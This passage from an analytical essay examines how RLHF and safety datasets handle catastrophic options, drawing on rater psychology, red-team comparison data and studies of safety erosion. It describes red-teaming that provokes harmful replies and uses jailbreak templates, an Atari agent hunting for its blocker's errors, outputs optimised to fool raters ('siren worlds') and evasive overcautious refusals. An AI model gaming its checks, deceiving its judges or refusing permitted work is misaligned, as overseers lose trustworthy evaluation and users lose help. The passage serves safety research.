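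The objection has little force for some machines. Engineers can cap an exoskeleton's torque or lock a joint at a given angle, and they can work out the right limit from mechanics and medical records without asking anyone to compare two falls. Text has no comparable setting to limit, so someone has to teach the difference between a chemistry lesson and a weapon recipe by example.

Safe RLHF's cost model shows how badly this can go. Pandit and colleagues had it rate a chatbot's reply to a novelist who wanted a character to pick a lock realistically. The chatbot had replied that this can't be done without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith. The cost model rated the reply unsafe, apparently because of its wording. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own chatbot, the cost model passed only 94. Experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, so it must have rejected more than 600 harmless answers.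 On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to separate alarming words from harmful requests, its verdicts scored 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human verdicts.

Pandit and colleagues attribute false alarms, in which safe answers are classified as harmful, partly to comparisons. When two harmless answers are compared, one must be ranked as more harmful, which raises its harm score. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but have only five labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score past the threshold for harmful. But this argument counts each label only once. In the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. The false alarms are real, but sensitivity to particular words seems a more likely cause than the number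 of comparisons.

Their replacement uses no comparisons. They trained a classifier on 2,500 prompts and answers, each labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored 0.91 on the same XSTest answers. The training data differed as well as the method, so this isn't a clean test of labels against comparisons. Still, it suggests that people who want catastrophes kept out of comparisons can answer the boundary objection. A learner needs examples of what the rule forbids, but it doesn't need anyone to say which of two forbidden things is better.

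That answer has limits. The 2,500 examples included jailbroken replies with harmful instructions, so someone still had to produce and read those replies, even though they were kept out of the comparisons. The labels also didn't fully separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Of 898 answers from the new chatbot that the classifier passed, experts judged 56 unsafe.

### Borders in the wrong place

Pandit and colleagues labelled an answer unsafe if it could help a wrongdoer, whatever the user's stated purpose. This protects against people who falsely claim to be novelists, but it also withholds useful answers from real novelists, toxicologists and apprentice locksmiths. If a model learns the border between safe and unsafe answers from labelled examples, developers can move it by adding more examples. If the border is a hard constraint, users' responses to preference questions can't shift it, by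 design.

Building the prohibition into the hypothesis space is worse, because the learner then misinterprets people's answers. For example, a designer might try to forbid a catastrophe by ruling out every set of preferences that could favour leaving the road, which usually goes with a catastrophe but isn't one itself. When drivers compare two clips in which a child runs out, they choose the car that swerves onto the verge. The learner can't conclude that they would rather leave the road than hit a child, so a thousand more drivers giving the same answer might only increase its confidence that drivers are careless.

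Designers can rewrite a rule in the next version even if the learner can't. People complain within days if a rule forbids too much, but designers may not find out that it forbids too little until the system does the thing they failed to forbid. This favours forbidding more than seems necessary when the harms are worst and correcting the rule later, as long as refusing does little harm. That is usually true for a chatbot, but not for the car with a child in front of it.

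### Avoidance that has to last

If even written rules take effect by training systems to avoid things, it matters how well systems learn to do so. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. The scheme needs no comparisons, and the agent never causes a catastrophe as long as the person pays attention.

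When the catastrophes were simple, the classifier stopped all of them without slowing the agent's learning. In Road Runner they were more complicated, since the agent could gain points by losing a life on purpose and replaying the first level. The agent came across situations that the classifier misjudged, and an agent rewarded for getting past a blocker is in effect searching for such mistakes, so the classifier reduced catastrophes but didn't eliminate them.

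The scheme also takes more labour as danger gets rarer. If the classifier needs 1,000 examples of a catastrophe that threatens once in 10,000 actions, somebody has to watch ten million actions. At one second each, that takes nearly a year of eight-hour days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the labour required would prevent the scheme from scaling to harder environments.

They also tried penalising an agent for its catastrophes without using a blocker, and that agent kept going back to them. Lipton and colleagues (2016) had explained why in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. An agent that gets good at avoiding a danger stops encountering it, so its recent experience contains no examples of it. As the network keeps adjusting to that experience, the low value it assigns to the dangerous states drifts upwards, and eventually the agent tries them again.

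Their remedy was a second network, trained on a store of past dangers, that estimates the chance that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. The agent then learns from the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

The first two terms, the immediate reward $r$ and the discounted value of the best next action, are standard. $F(s')$ is the estimated danger of the next state, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Like ReQueST's penalty, this one is fixed and applies to a learned class, but its memory of danger doesn't depend on the agent continuing to encounter it.

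Language models lose their caution in a similar way. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained small open models to handle harmful requests, then trained them further, and measured at each stage how often they gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Safe answers used in training | Harmful after safety training | Harmful after further training |
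|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations fitted to the request | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Explanations fitted to the request | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Zhang and colleagues think that models learn a stock refusal as an isolated habit. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. In another test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated sentence, which suggests that it learned a string of words and not much about harm. Replies that explained what was wrong with the particular request lasted better, though most of the answers were still harmful in the end. Including safety examples in the later training doesn't reliably prevent the loss either.

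These are small models with light safety training, and the leading companies' systems may well retain more of their safety training. But the result is a problem for both sides of the argument about catastrophic comparisons, because even if people judge a dangerous option and the model learns the right lesson, later training on harmless material such as recipes and spreadsheets can undo it.

One way around this is to keep the safeguard outside the model. A separate blocker like Saunders and colleagues' has its own weights, so retraining the main system doesn't change it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does something similar for Safe RLHF. It leaves the model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, whereas most follow-ups to Safe RLHF, including SafeDPO, change the weights. A company that runs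 its own chatbot can keep such a safeguard on, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it off.

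## How reliable people are when they judge rare and extreme harms

Comparisons, safe-or-unsafe labels and automatic filters all depend at some stage on a person recognising a catastrophic option. That person may know that a recipe is lethal but click on the wrong answer, may have no settled opinion and answer differently next week, or may study a dangerous option carefully and see nothing wrong with it. Asking more people helps with stray clicks, but if nobody can see the danger, a larger group will only approve the option with more confidence.

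### Spotting one answer in ten thousand

Suppose one chatbot answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, and raters check a million answers. They catch 90% of the catastrophic ones and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. That gives 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flags are right. Now suppose developers add dangerous answers on purpose until one in ten is catastrophic. Out of a million answers, the same raters produce 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 false alarms, so about 91% of the flags are right.

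This is a good argument for deliberately showing people dangerous answers. A model trained on the first set of flags would learn mostly from harmless answers that looked alarming. Developers can have other raters check the flags, but each check misses some catastrophic answers. If a second rater's mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 correct flags and about 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the flags are right. After a third check, nearly 99% are right, but the raters have missed 27 of the 100 catastrophic answers.

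A catch rate of 90% is probably too generous for something so rare. People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer, which was wrong for these cells.

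The students were not doctors, and a poison recipe may be easier to recognise than a cancerous cell, so the exact figure won't apply here. But Epping and colleagues point to the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. If the raters in the example caught only half of the catastrophic answers, they would produce 50 correct flags and roughly 10,000 false alarms.

Showing people more examples of the rare case, with feedback, can partly remedy this. DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, gives feedback on some images with known answers. Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells to 50% in the feedback images while keeping it at 20% in the real work, and people missed fewer of them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. Developers could similarly mix known dangerous answers into raters' practice questions, even if they kept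 such answers out of the comparisons used for training, though the raters would still have to read them.

### How slips limit a score

Slips also limit what the Bradley–Terry model can learn from a comparison that everyone finds obvious. Suppose 5% of recorded choices are wrong, whatever the options are. People will then appear to prefer a harmless answer to a nerve-agent recipe 95% of the time. The score gap $\Delta$ that fits this is

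$$\sigma(\Delta)=0.95,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\ln 19\approx 2.94$$

This calculation uses only one fact about the recipe, which is that people know it is worse. A gibberish reply would also lose to the harmless answer 95% of the time, so it would get the same score as the recipe.

Under the RLHF formula with a penalty weight of 1, a gap of 2.94 divides the odds of the recipe, compared with the harmless answer, by 19. If the starting model gave the recipe in 1% of its replies to some request, the ideal trained system would still give it in about 0.05%, or roughly 530 times in a million such requests.

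Developers can lower the penalty weight, which makes each point of score count for more. At a weight of 0.1, the same gap divides the odds by about six trillion. But the lower weight also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If the model overrates an answer by one point, that answer becomes 22,000 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others.

Adding a mildly harmful option can widen the estimated gap between the harmless answer and the recipe. If people choose the harmless answer over the mildly harmful one 95% of the time, and the mildly harmful one over the recipe 95% of the time, the two gaps add up to 5.89. The recipe's share then falls from 1% to about 0.003%. This works best if nobody compares the harmless answer with the recipe directly, because a 5% error rate in that comparison would imply a gap of only 2.94 and pull the total back down.

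A better remedy, first used in 2017, is to build the slips into the model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short clips. As the research group behind vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024) explains, they assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. Half of those random choices are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to a 5% error rate:

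$$P(A\succ B)=0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)+0.05$$

No option can now win more than 95% of comparisons, however large the gap, so the cap on the fitted gap disappears. But large gaps are still hard to estimate, because gaps of 5 and 10 predict almost the same share of correct choices, 94.4% and 95.0%. The result is also sensitive to the assumed error rate. If developers assume 4% when the true figure is 5%, the fitted gap is capped again at about 4.5, which is higher than the original cap.

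### Answers that change

The 5% error rate in these calculations is invented, and real rates vary with the question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many years of life they stood to gain. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions.

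On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight features. Even then, a participant could reasonably choose the other patient because they cared most about the eighth feature, so choosing between a harmless answer and a nerve-agent recipe should be easier. The error rate for obvious catastrophes may therefore be well below 5%, but even a 1% error rate would cap the gap at 4.6, and errors would have to be far rarer to raise the cap by much.

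Some of these changes may be improvements. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which several people, while explaining their reasoning, changed their minds about whether a feature should count. A recorded choice does not show whether someone has thought harder or is just tired.

Ratings of harm can be even less stable. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of near-duplicate pairs. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

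Ratings are unstable for serious dangers as well as for harmless prompts like "Hello". One PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

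The paper's main result is that removing the least consistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by about 13 points. Both numbers may be too high. In the appendix, 13.19 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally often, removing one would move the overall average by only six or seven points. In simulated votes with five raters each, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. The 18.6% may come from adding these two counts.

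The less consistent raters were also more lenient, so the direction of the difference matters more than its exact size. If their lenient ratings are mistakes, they won't cancel out, and a reward model trained on everyone's ratings will learn to treat dangerous requests as safer than they are.

But some of this apparent inconsistency could be careful reading, because of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured it. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and counted people as inconsistent if their ratings within a theme varied about as much as their ratings of random prompts. Someone who carefully separates a question about the risks of household objects from a request for instructions will give widely varying ratings within the self-harm theme, while someone who condemns everything on the subject will look consistent and strict. Careful reading can't explain the ratings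 of the two reactor prompts, though.

Neither rating answers one at a time nor comparing them directly solves the problem of unreliable judgment. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people do both with the same 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Raters agreed about equally well in both formats, but the preference implied by a person's separate ratings matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and outright reversals made up 12%. People also disagreed about different items in each format, so the difficulty seems to come partly from how the question is asked.

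This result is mildly encouraging for designers who want to keep catastrophic options out of comparisons, because labelling dangerous answers one at a time doesn't appear less reliable than comparing them. But half of the pairs came from data on helpfulness, and Dsouza and Kovatchev asked only about general quality, so their result may not hold for extreme harms.

### Choices people would rather not make

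Answers to some questions about extreme harms are also unstable because people object to the questions. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) argues that values people refuse to trade for anything else are absolute rules about actions, and that people who hold them tend to get angry when asked for a trade-off, or deny that one is needed. Such people also tend to care little about quantity. A rater who thinks all help with mass murder is equally forbidden may see no difference between a plan that could kill 100 people and one that could kill 10,000. If that rater picks at random, the Bradley–Terry model will score the two plans as equally bad.

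The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes between taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, and tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues had 228 people read about a hospital director. In one version, he could pay a million dollars for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. In the other, there was only one liver, and he had to choose between that boy and another sick boy.

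When Robert had to choose between Johnny and the money, people were angrier if he thought about it for a long time, even if he saved Johnny. Their outrage averaged 3.43 on a seven-point scale if he saved Johnny after long thought and 1.51 if he saved him quickly. When the choice was between two boys, people were less angry if he took a long time.

The experiment measured anger at someone else's decision, so it doesn't show that people answer such questions erratically, but it suggests which questions raters will resent. A choice between two atrocities is a tragic trade-off, which people find painful but legitimate. A question about how much convenience would justify a small risk of an atrocity is closer to a taboo trade-off. Standard gamble questions are similar, so raters may resent them too.

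Most people can choose between two protected values when they have to. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to imagine being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. When both programmes involved protected values, people gave one of them priority in 53% of cases and preferred to cut some of both in 35%. They thought both cuts would be wrong in only 7% of cases. In 23%, however, they said such choices can always be avoided, and someone who believes that has little reason to take the comparison seriously. Cutting a budget is also much less horrifying than helping with a massacre, so refusals could be more common when the options are catastrophic.

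People also compromise on protected values when the risk is small. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked about a genetically engineered wheat that might cause deaths or extinctions. Some people said they would accept it only if it caused no harm, or would not accept it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these people approved the wheat in 43% of cases, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten. If people treat a value as absolute in one question and tradeable in the next, designers can't use either answer to measure how bad a catastrophe would be.

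These problems are minor when the choice is between something horrific and something harmless. Students in Zurich made various choices and rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 7. The average was 5.25 when both options involved a sacred value, 2.89 for an ordinary choice between jobs, and 2.34 when only one option involved a sacred value, such as protecting a village from floods instead of improving the look of its square. So a sacred value can make a decision easier if only one of the options threatens it.

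People's disapproval also seems fairly stable. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) gave 248 people descriptions of objectionable proposals, such as taking organs from patients in deep comas. They measured disapproval in six ways, including how much money people would need before they approved. People were consistent about what they disapproved of, but the amounts they named were better understood as expressions of an attitude than as prices. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values were immune to changes of wording that swayed people with few protected values.

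People can therefore be trusted to say that a recognisable catastrophe is worse than a harmless option, but they are much less reliable when they say how much worse it is or rank two catastrophes. Unfortunately, the comparison they are best at is also the one in which accidental wrong choices limit how far apart the two options' scores can be.

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people respond to taboo proposals mainly out of emotion, which a dull laboratory procedure may not provoke. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, notes that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as a routine or tragic one. An AI system that writes the options also chooses how to present them, which may affect people's answers.

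### Danger that looks like a good answer

Suppose an AI agent maintains a hospital's software and offers two versions of an update. One is clumsy but safe, and the other is fast and tidy but has a flaw that would let an outsider switch off the ventilators. Raters who don't notice the flaw will choose the tidy version, and will choose it again if asked later. If they choose it 95% of the time, the reward model will score the dangerous update 2.94 points above the safe one, and training at a penalty weight of 1 will multiply the odds of the dangerous update over the safe one by 19. Adding more raters who miss the flaw would make the estimate of their preference more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

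Christiano wanted other AI systems to help people judge because of this problem. He specified that people and their AI helpers together should be more competent than the system in training. This is demanding, because the developers of the most capable system may have nothing more capable to help them judge it.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, described an extreme version of this worry in a thought experiment about "siren worlds". A malicious superintelligence designs possible futures and shows them to people, who can inspect each one before deciding whether to bring it about. Because a whole future is far more complicated than what people can check, the AI can design one that passes every check and seems irresistible, while hiding terrible suffering in the parts that nobody examines.

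If such worlds are possible, a broad enough search for the world that looks best to people will find one, even without a malicious designer. Armstrong also described "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil but are so heavily optimised to seem good that they may be terrible in every other way.

In preference elicitation, the danger depends on how hard someone searches for options that people will like. Suppose one option in a million is a siren, a catastrophic option that people prefer to everything else. If a program draws 1,000 options at random, the chance that they include a siren is about 0.1%. If it searches ten million options for the one people would like best, it will almost certainly find a siren. Armstrong therefore suggested searching fewer options, or taking one that is good enough instead of the one that looks best. The drawback is that a small random sample may contain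 nothing very good.

The thought experiment can't show how common sirens are, and it assumes a far more extensive search than comparing two chatbot answers requires. But reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that score well with a model of human judgment, so a weaker version of the problem arises in ordinary training. The problem also affects ReQueST's highest-reward queries, which can correct the reward model only when people can see the error; if a behaviour scores highly because it fools people, they will confirm the score.

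### Whether AI systems can help the judge

Christiano's proposal depends on AI systems noticing what people miss. Two recent papers on AI reviewers are discouraging, although neither tests a person and an AI system working together.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares three AI reviewers with people who had raised 1,912 concerns about the instruction files used by AI agents. The AI reviewers found 5% to 7% of the concerns that could be checked against facts, such as outdated information or commands that wouldn't run. The best reviewer found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should be there. The files' authors acted on 71% of the missed concerns with a recorded outcome, so the missed concerns were not trivial.

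This shows that AI reviewers could not have replaced the people. It is weaker evidence about whether AI reviewers could help them, because the comparison counted only problems that people had already found, and an assistant would be most useful for finding the ones they overlook.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing when something important was missing. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes, failed to make the judges usable. This weakness would matter for catastrophes, since leaving out a shutdown step can make a plan for running a chemical plant dangerous even if everything in the plan is correct.

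People did not do well on a similar task either. The same paper cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients with planted errors and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They were about as good at catching omissions as false statements. The physicians were experts reviewing short messages in their own field, so there is little reason to expect non-experts to do better with longer and more technical material.

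An AI assistant helps a person more when the two make different mistakes. If a physician and an AI judge each catch 30% of errors, together they catch 51% if their misses are independent, but only 30% if they miss the same errors. An assistant built from the same model as the system it checks seems more likely to share that system's blind spots, and if the system is trying to deceive people, the assistant may not be trustworthy either.

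### Keeping out what nobody recognises

If people can't judge a hidden danger, keeping such options out of comparisons may not solve the problem, because somebody has to recognise an option as catastrophic before leaving it out.

When catastrophic answers are rare but people can recognise them, excluding flagged answers works better than using the flags as training labels. Suppose developers discard everything flagged by the raters who checked a million answers. That removes 90 of the 100 catastrophic answers and 1% of the harmless ones, so about one remaining answer in 99,000 is catastrophic, down from one in 10,000. The 9,999 false alarms would have ruined a set of training labels, but here they shrink the dataset by only about 1%. However, the discarded answers will include many harmless ones on alarming subjects, such as replies to doctors who treat poisonings, so the trained system will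 get less practice with those.

If the raters recognise only 5% of hidden dangers, however, a filter built on their judgment leaves the other 95% in the data. Those that remain look fine, so people may well choose them when they come up in a comparison. Exclusion then removes the catastrophes that people would have judged correctly and leaves the ones they would get wrong. Deliberately showing people more hidden dangers wouldn't help either, if they can't see what is wrong.

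Developers can plant some dangers themselves, so that the labels don't depend on raters recognising the danger. An engineer who puts a flaw into a software update can label the update as dangerous even if no rater would have noticed the flaw. This favours constructing catastrophic options on purpose, at least inside a secure test environment. But the method covers only the kinds of flaw that the engineer can think of, and a model might learn to recognise planted flaws without getting better at finding real ones, as may have happened with Redwood's contractors and their staged injuries.

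Physical limits, such as locked joints on an exoskeleton, can work even if nobody recognises the danger. If a hospital's ventilators aren't connected to the software an agent maintains, a flaw in an update to that software can't switch them off.

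## What red-team comparison datasets have shown

A chatbot has no moving parts to restrict, so developers have mostly tried to teach it what to avoid by example. Since at least 2022, some have paid people to provoke harmful answers and compare the results. This red-team comparison data is the main real-world test of including harmful options in preference questions. The early collections are still in use. The safety training method in *Suan* (2026) draws 50,000 pairs from data Anthropic released in 2022.

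### Picking the worse answer

In Anthropic's study, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to talk to a 52-billion-parameter language model and try to make it misbehave, for instance by helping plan a bank robbery or using abusive language. At each turn the model offered two replies. The worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The base dataset held 42,000 of these comparisons. Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. They could also indicate how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

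Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe the same project and give two reasons for asking workers to pick the more harmful of two replies. This produces pairs labelled by which reply is more harmful, and it speeds up the search for failures. If a model gives a harmful reply one time in ten, a worker who picks the more harmful reply will have a harmful one to build on in the next message 19% of the time, compared with 1% for a worker who picks the less harmful reply.

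The comparisons helped make models safer. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Ganguli and colleagues compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and found that larger RLHF models were harder to provoke, while size made no difference for plain language models. The hardest to provoke at every size were models that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that the reward model rated least harmful, though often by being evasive. The reward model also gave lower scores to harmful replies in conversations that other researchers had collected, so it had learned more than the habits of Anthropic's own workers.

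Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness usually preferred the more harmful reply in the harmlessness pairs, scoring much worse than chance. This makes sense, because a plan is more useful than a refusal to someone who wants to rob a bank. The result is good evidence against removing harmful options from comparisons without replacing them with anything. Labeling single replies as safe or unsafe might also have fixed the problem, but the study didn't test that.

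### Models that learned only what to avoid

The harm data also caused many of the models trained earlier in the project to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a prompt designed to provoke harm, and a model can learn to give it just by recognising harmful requests.

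Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain what is wrong with a request and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Their data made this very hard to learn. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, and after each one the conversation continued with the worse of the two replies. Roughly three-quarters of the comparisons therefore came from conversations that were already going badly, with no examples of how a good assistant would have handled the earlier turns. They concluded that models could learn from the data what not to do, but not what a good reply would be.

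The researchers partly fixed the evasiveness by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also recommended that other developers let people choose the better reply. But in early versions of the experiment, workers had to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply. Some found this confusing, since someone who has coaxed a model into planning a robbery will naturally want to select the plan, and the confusion often led to errors in the data.

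For any single pair, picking the more harmful reply gives the same information as picking the less harmful one, but it changes where the conversation goes next. Developers could therefore let workers keep picking the worse reply but continue a random subset of conversations from the other one. They would also need to ask which reply is better overall, because a blunt refusal is very hard to beat when workers compare replies only on harm.

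The judgments were noisy as well. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If both groups made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong about a quarter of the time. This isn't an error rate for recognising danger, because the sample came from a pool with about twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. AI judges haven't established that rate either. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one judge confirmed 191 wrong labels among 450 suspicious pairs from the data, but three judges agreed on only 38.

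### The reply that was left over

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. Of these, 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing a string of punctuation or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

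These results are less surprising given that the workers clicked on the worse reply. The "preferred" reply was the one they left, and nobody had said it was good. The usual DPO recipe adds to the problem because it begins by training the model to imitate the preferred replies, and more than four in ten of those in the harmlessness part of this dataset are harmful.

When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, raters wrote a prompt and chose between two replies. For safety comparisons, they also recorded whether each reply was safe. Only the preferred reply was safe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. The replies in more than four in five pairs were therefore either both safe or both unsafe, and the raters' preferences between them would not have been enough to work out where the border between safe and unsafe was.

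Meta dropped every pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer reply. This was a mild way of ruling out a preference in advance, since raters still saw the dangerous reply but the reward model was never trained on a judgment that favoured it over a safe one. The filter keeps slips and pranks out of training, but it can also hide mistakes in the safety rule. If a rater labels a harmless explanation of how locks work as unsafe, and then prefers it to a refusal, the filter drops the pair and nobody learns that the label was too strict.

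Raters also said how much better the preferred reply was, and this made a large difference to how well Meta's safety reward model could predict their choices:

| How much better the rater found the preferred reply | Safety pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% |

This is encouraging for anyone who wants catastrophic options in comparisons, since a choice between a nerve-agent recipe and a refusal ought to fall in the top row. But even in that row, the reward model misranked about one pair in 18. Meta's helpfulness reward model, whose training included some of the safety comparisons, ranked 62.8% of all the safety pairs correctly, close to the specialised model's 64.5%. Including some harm comparisons in the training data may therefore be enough to prevent the reversal that Anthropic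 saw in models trained on helpfulness.

Meta built the strength of preference into training by adding a margin, $m$, to the usual formula:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other one, and $m$ is larger when the rater saw a bigger difference. Without a margin, a score gap of 3 leaves a loss of only 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training. With a margin of 3, the same gap leaves a loss of 0.69, the same as for a random guess without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin supplies some of the information about size that a plain comparison lacks. But the scale has only four steps, so a polite refusal is rated "significantly better" whether the alternative is an insult or a working recipe for a nerve agent.

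### Separate questions and levels of severity

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, recorded in more detail how bad an answer is. Their Peking University dataset contains 265,000 questions with answers. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, assigned the unsafe ones to any of 19 categories of harm, and gave them one of three levels of severity. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons. As in Safe RLHF, annotators said separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful, but they also gave an overall verdict so that researchers could compare separate judgments with a single one.

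One question in the dataset asks for the best way to hack into a government database. Both answers recommend spear-phishing, or sending emails that appear to come from someone the victim trusts. The annotators marked both as severely harmful, but judged the longer answer more helpful and the shorter one less harmful. A single overall verdict would not have shown that the two rankings differed.

Ji and colleagues trained three small open models on each kind of judgment and compared the results with the original models. The newest model gave the more harmless answer 92.5% of the time after training on separate judgments, compared with 86.8% after training on overall ones. There was hardly any difference for the oldest model. But they used Safe RLHF for the separate judgments and ordinary RLHF for the overall ones, so the gain may come from the training method and not from asking two questions.

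Researchers and annotators agreed 83.8% of the time, far more often than in Anthropic's study. However, the annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and explanations before they decided. This can make people more consistent without making them more accurate, especially when a danger is hard to see and GPT-4 has missed it.

### Leaving the dangerous pairs to software

Some developers now generate their safety comparisons automatically. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report on one of its open language models, describes a reward model trained partly on safety comparisons produced by software, although most of the data sources the report names are collections of human preferences.

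For each harmful prompt, NVIDIA collected replies from five open models. It got suitable refusals by adding instructions to the prompt, such as encouraging the model to suggest a helpline when the subject was self-harm. It got harmful replies by using jailbreak templates or simply asking, and it checked the replies with a safety classifier. It then labeled the refusal as preferred and the harmful answer as rejected. For harmless prompts, it labeled a normal answer as preferred over a needless refusal.

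This design addresses two weaknesses of the 2022 data. The reward model learns to score evasive replies lower, and every pair has an acceptable winner, at least according to the classifier. Few pairs in the older datasets meet that standard. When *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an AI filter to keep only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser, 11.8% of the pairs from Anthropic's and Peking University's data passed. Using software also spares raters the distress of reading the harmful replies.

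But the classifier now has to detect harmful replies. If it misses one, that reply can't become a rejected answer and could even become a preferred one. The pairs may also be too easy. A reward model has to use the prompt to determine whether refusing is right, but it can rank these pairs correctly without learning which of two detailed chemistry answers reveals too much. NVIDIA's benchmarks for the finished model cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not safety, so its report provides little evidence of how well the pairs worked.

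*ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does give safety results for a similar approach. Its dataset has 53,101 prompts for chatbots that can see images, each with replies from nine models. A large model compared pairs of replies for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The researchers used these judgments to train two reward models, which then scored all nine replies. The reply with the best combined score became the preferred one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from the rest. People contributed some of the example prompts but did not choose between replies.

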